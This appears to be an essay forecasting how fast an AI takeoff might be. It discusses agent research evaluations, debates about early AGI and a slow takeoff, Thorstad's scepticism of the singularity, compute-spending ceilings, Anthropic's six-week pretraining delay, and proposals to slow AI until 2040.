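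*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI agents that did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. The authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. They mostly responded to criticism in automated reviews by adding caveats. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent.

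Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. One reader pointed out that failures such as stopping early may be due more to the software that organises the agents' work than to the models. Still, the result fits METR's finding two months later that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of Anthropic's model training.

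AI has done far better where it can check its own answers. In September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor accept that progress will be quick wherever success is easy to verify, including in making AI more efficient, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress overall. They plan to repeat their evaluations regularly. If agents start to pass them, the strongest current evidence for a slow transition in ability will be gone.

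### Early AGI, slow takeoff

Many people now expect human-level AI soon but don't expect the world to change much. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that this combination explains much of the remaining disagreement about how dangerous AI is. A decade ago, people argued about whether AGI was 20 years or more than a century away. Today even people who aren't very worried may expect it within five years, but they assume that change will be very slow afterward.

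Cotra compares views by asking how fast physical technology would advance. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would these fields make each calendar year?

On the fast view, little happens at first, while AI improves itself inside data centres for some months. Then centuries' worth of technology arrives within months, weeks or even days. On what specialists call the slow view, AI can't accelerate until robots also automate chipmaking and everything else AI depends on, so change is more gradual, but the world is still unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics instead think automated science would speed things up modestly, or would only prevent a slowdown that was coming anyway.

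If AI made technological progress 1.5 times faster, advances that would otherwise take a century would take 67 years. They would take ten years if progress were 10 times faster, and one year if it were 100 times faster.

It is consistent to expect both early AGI and a takeoff lasting decades, but only if science is limited mainly by something other than thinking. That may be true of fields that depend on slow experiments. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, agree that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. But it is much harder to believe that thinking is not the main limit in every field.

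Cotra also thinks some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. People who expect AGI within a year or two often have in mind a weaker system that can't do everything a scientist does. The remaining improvements then count as part of the takeoff, which makes it look longer. A person who says "AGI in 2027, superintelligence in 2040" and one who says "AGI in 2038, superintelligence in 2040" might be predicting the same events.

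### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect self-improving AI to improve faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Accelerating growth rarely lasts, so he thinks this prediction needs unusually strong evidence. Chalmers, for example, assumes that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. A few comparisons between people can't show that this would remain true over many generations of machines.

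Thorstad's first specific reason is that good ideas get harder to find, as they did for computer chips. A fast-growing automated workforce could outweigh this, but only if the returns to research effort, r, stay above 1. Estimates of r are too close to 1 to tell whether they will.

He also points to physical limits. Transistors can't shrink much further once they are only a few atoms across, and more computing takes more energy and money. This is true, but it is weak evidence about the next few decades. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that better chips and software could still increase effective compute by far more than a factor of ten billion, the increase that Davidson and Houlden roughly equate with superintelligence. These estimates are speculative, but they would have to be far too high for physical limits to stop AI short of superintelligence.

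His most serious argument is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess and weather forecasting, for instance, steady improvement has required exponentially more computing power. If the same is true of AI in general, it will keep improving at a steady rate only while effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

Even without runaway growth, the transition could still be fast. In Eth and Davidson's example with r at 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet software still improves 32-fold in under a year. Thorstad makes a strong case against an unlimited explosion, but a weaker one against a large burst of progress that later fades. The doubling of Anthropic's pace in 2026 also provides some of the evidence for the fast view that he found missing, though about a year of data can't show that the acceleration will last. Genewein and colleagues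 agree with him that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They expect obstacles to eventually bend the curve into an S shape, but say nobody knows when, because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

### When spending stops growing

Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and it can't do so for long. If the industry spends $500 billion this year, annual spending at that growth rate would reach about $8 trillion after three years and $49 trillion after five, which is roughly half of the world's current annual output. Unless AI makes the world economy much larger, growth in spending has to slow sharply by the early 2030s, and it will slow sooner if investors lose confidence or power stations take too long to build.

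METR's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, estimates how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress. In their model, companies need computing power both to train larger models and to discover better algorithms. Since computing power and AI's time horizon have both grown at steady rates, they conclude that the growth of one should be proportional to the growth of the other. If computing power grew about twofold a year instead of nearly fourfold, the time horizon would double every eight months instead of every four, as it does now. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, they find that AI able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability could arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

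That result depends on the assumption that better software alone can't set off an explosion, which rules out the fast view. The model therefore can't show that a slowdown in computing would prevent an explosion, though it indicates how long the delay could be if software and hardware have to advance together.

The next table applies the same idea to the whole transition. It starts from the annual growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use and shows how long a ten-billion-fold increase in effective compute would take as each source of growth weakens.

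| Growth in spending | Better chips | Better software | Effective compute | Time to grow ten-billion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 11-fold a year | 9.5 years |
| None | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5-fold a year | 15 years |
| None | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold a year | 28 years |
| None | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold a year | 63 years |

If spending stopped growing, that alone would add only about six years to the transition. The transition is likely to take decades only if software progress slows too. The table also leaves out any speedup from AI, so the last two rows describe a world in which millions of AIs doing research find improvements more slowly than a few thousand people did in the early 2020s.

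Software and spending could slow at about the same time. In Davidson and Houlden's central run, which holds hardware fixed, automated research makes very fast progress for two years and then loses most of its speed. In its first six years, it makes seven of the ten years of progress needed for superintelligence. If full automation came in 2028, software would be slowing around 2030, just as spending approached its ceiling. If AI improved at the slowest rate in the table after those six years, the last three years of progress would take another 19 years, for a total of 25.

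This combination is pessimistic because the company gets no new chips for the first six years. People living through the transition might still not call it slow, since most of the improvement would come in the first two years. AI would spend the following decades far above human level in many fields but short of superintelligence in all of them.

### Six weeks' delay, three days' difference

People could also lengthen the transition on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and gives Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its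 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project expects it to barely delay dangerous AI. The group's model gives a median delay of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

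The effect is so small because Anthropic is delaying only a training run. Its staff and existing AIs keep looking for better methods, and the run can use whatever they find. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, six weeks of improvements make the run about 13% more efficient than it would have been in November. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, going without it for those 42 days would set research back by two and a half days.

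As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This could matter more, because it would slow the feedback loop in every round. Amodei proposes a law that would make all companies wait 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen the period. Lifland's median estimates, below, assume that each waiting period applies throughout the takeoff. For the longer one, they also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model.

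| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates come from the AI Futures Model, and Lifland says they are highly uncertain, but no plausible error would turn a few months into decades. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This might slow progress more than the training delay does, because it takes effort away from capabilities research, unless AI can do the work those researchers left.

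### Holding superintelligence back until 2040

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants AI companies to slow down but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues this because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are great. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the first point more bluntly in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States can therefore add only about a year to the transition by acting alone without losing its lead.

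Anything much longer would need an agreement with China. In July 2026, six researchers at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence until that year. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises its main measures as slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. If AI could do all AI research by 2028, the plan would make the transition last 12 years. The researchers don't think superintelligence can be prevented for ever, and they want time to prepare for it.

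Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because he doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. How long a delay is worth having depends mostly on this dispute about safety, which can't be settled by forecasting AI progress.

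Chan and colleagues want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They want these measures ready beforehand, since AI could advance faster than legislators normally act. They don't set a date, and their proposals would cost much less than a 12-year delay and be useful even if no explosion came. But measuring an acceleration doesn't slow it, so their plan lengthens the transition only if governments later decide to use the powers they have prepared.

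Any limit is hard to verify because a company can use a new model internally long before outsiders know it exists. Chan and colleagues report that current disclosure laws either don't properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what companies must measure. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than have officials judge whether each model is safe enough. He expects decisions about individual models to be contested because anyone's assessment of the risks is so poor. A numerical cap would leave less to judgment, but inspectors would have to tell research apart from ordinary customer use on the same chips, in China as well as in the United States.

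A cap would also get weaker as software improved. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, the computers allowed in 2028 could do more than 500,000 times as much by 2040. The cap should slow that improvement by limiting experiments, though nobody knows by how much. An agreement meant to last 12 years would probably still have to tighten its limits over time.

Delay has drawbacks even if every country complies. Chan and colleagues think fast AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. If so, some people who would have lived to receive those cures would die during a delay. Narayanan objects that many defences against superintelligence concentrate power in a few companies and governments. He also argues that restricting who can have a technology makes the shock more sudden when the restrictions fail. A long pause could have that effect if chip factories kept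 running, because whoever broke the agreement first could use years of accumulated hardware. The rest of the transition could then be very short.
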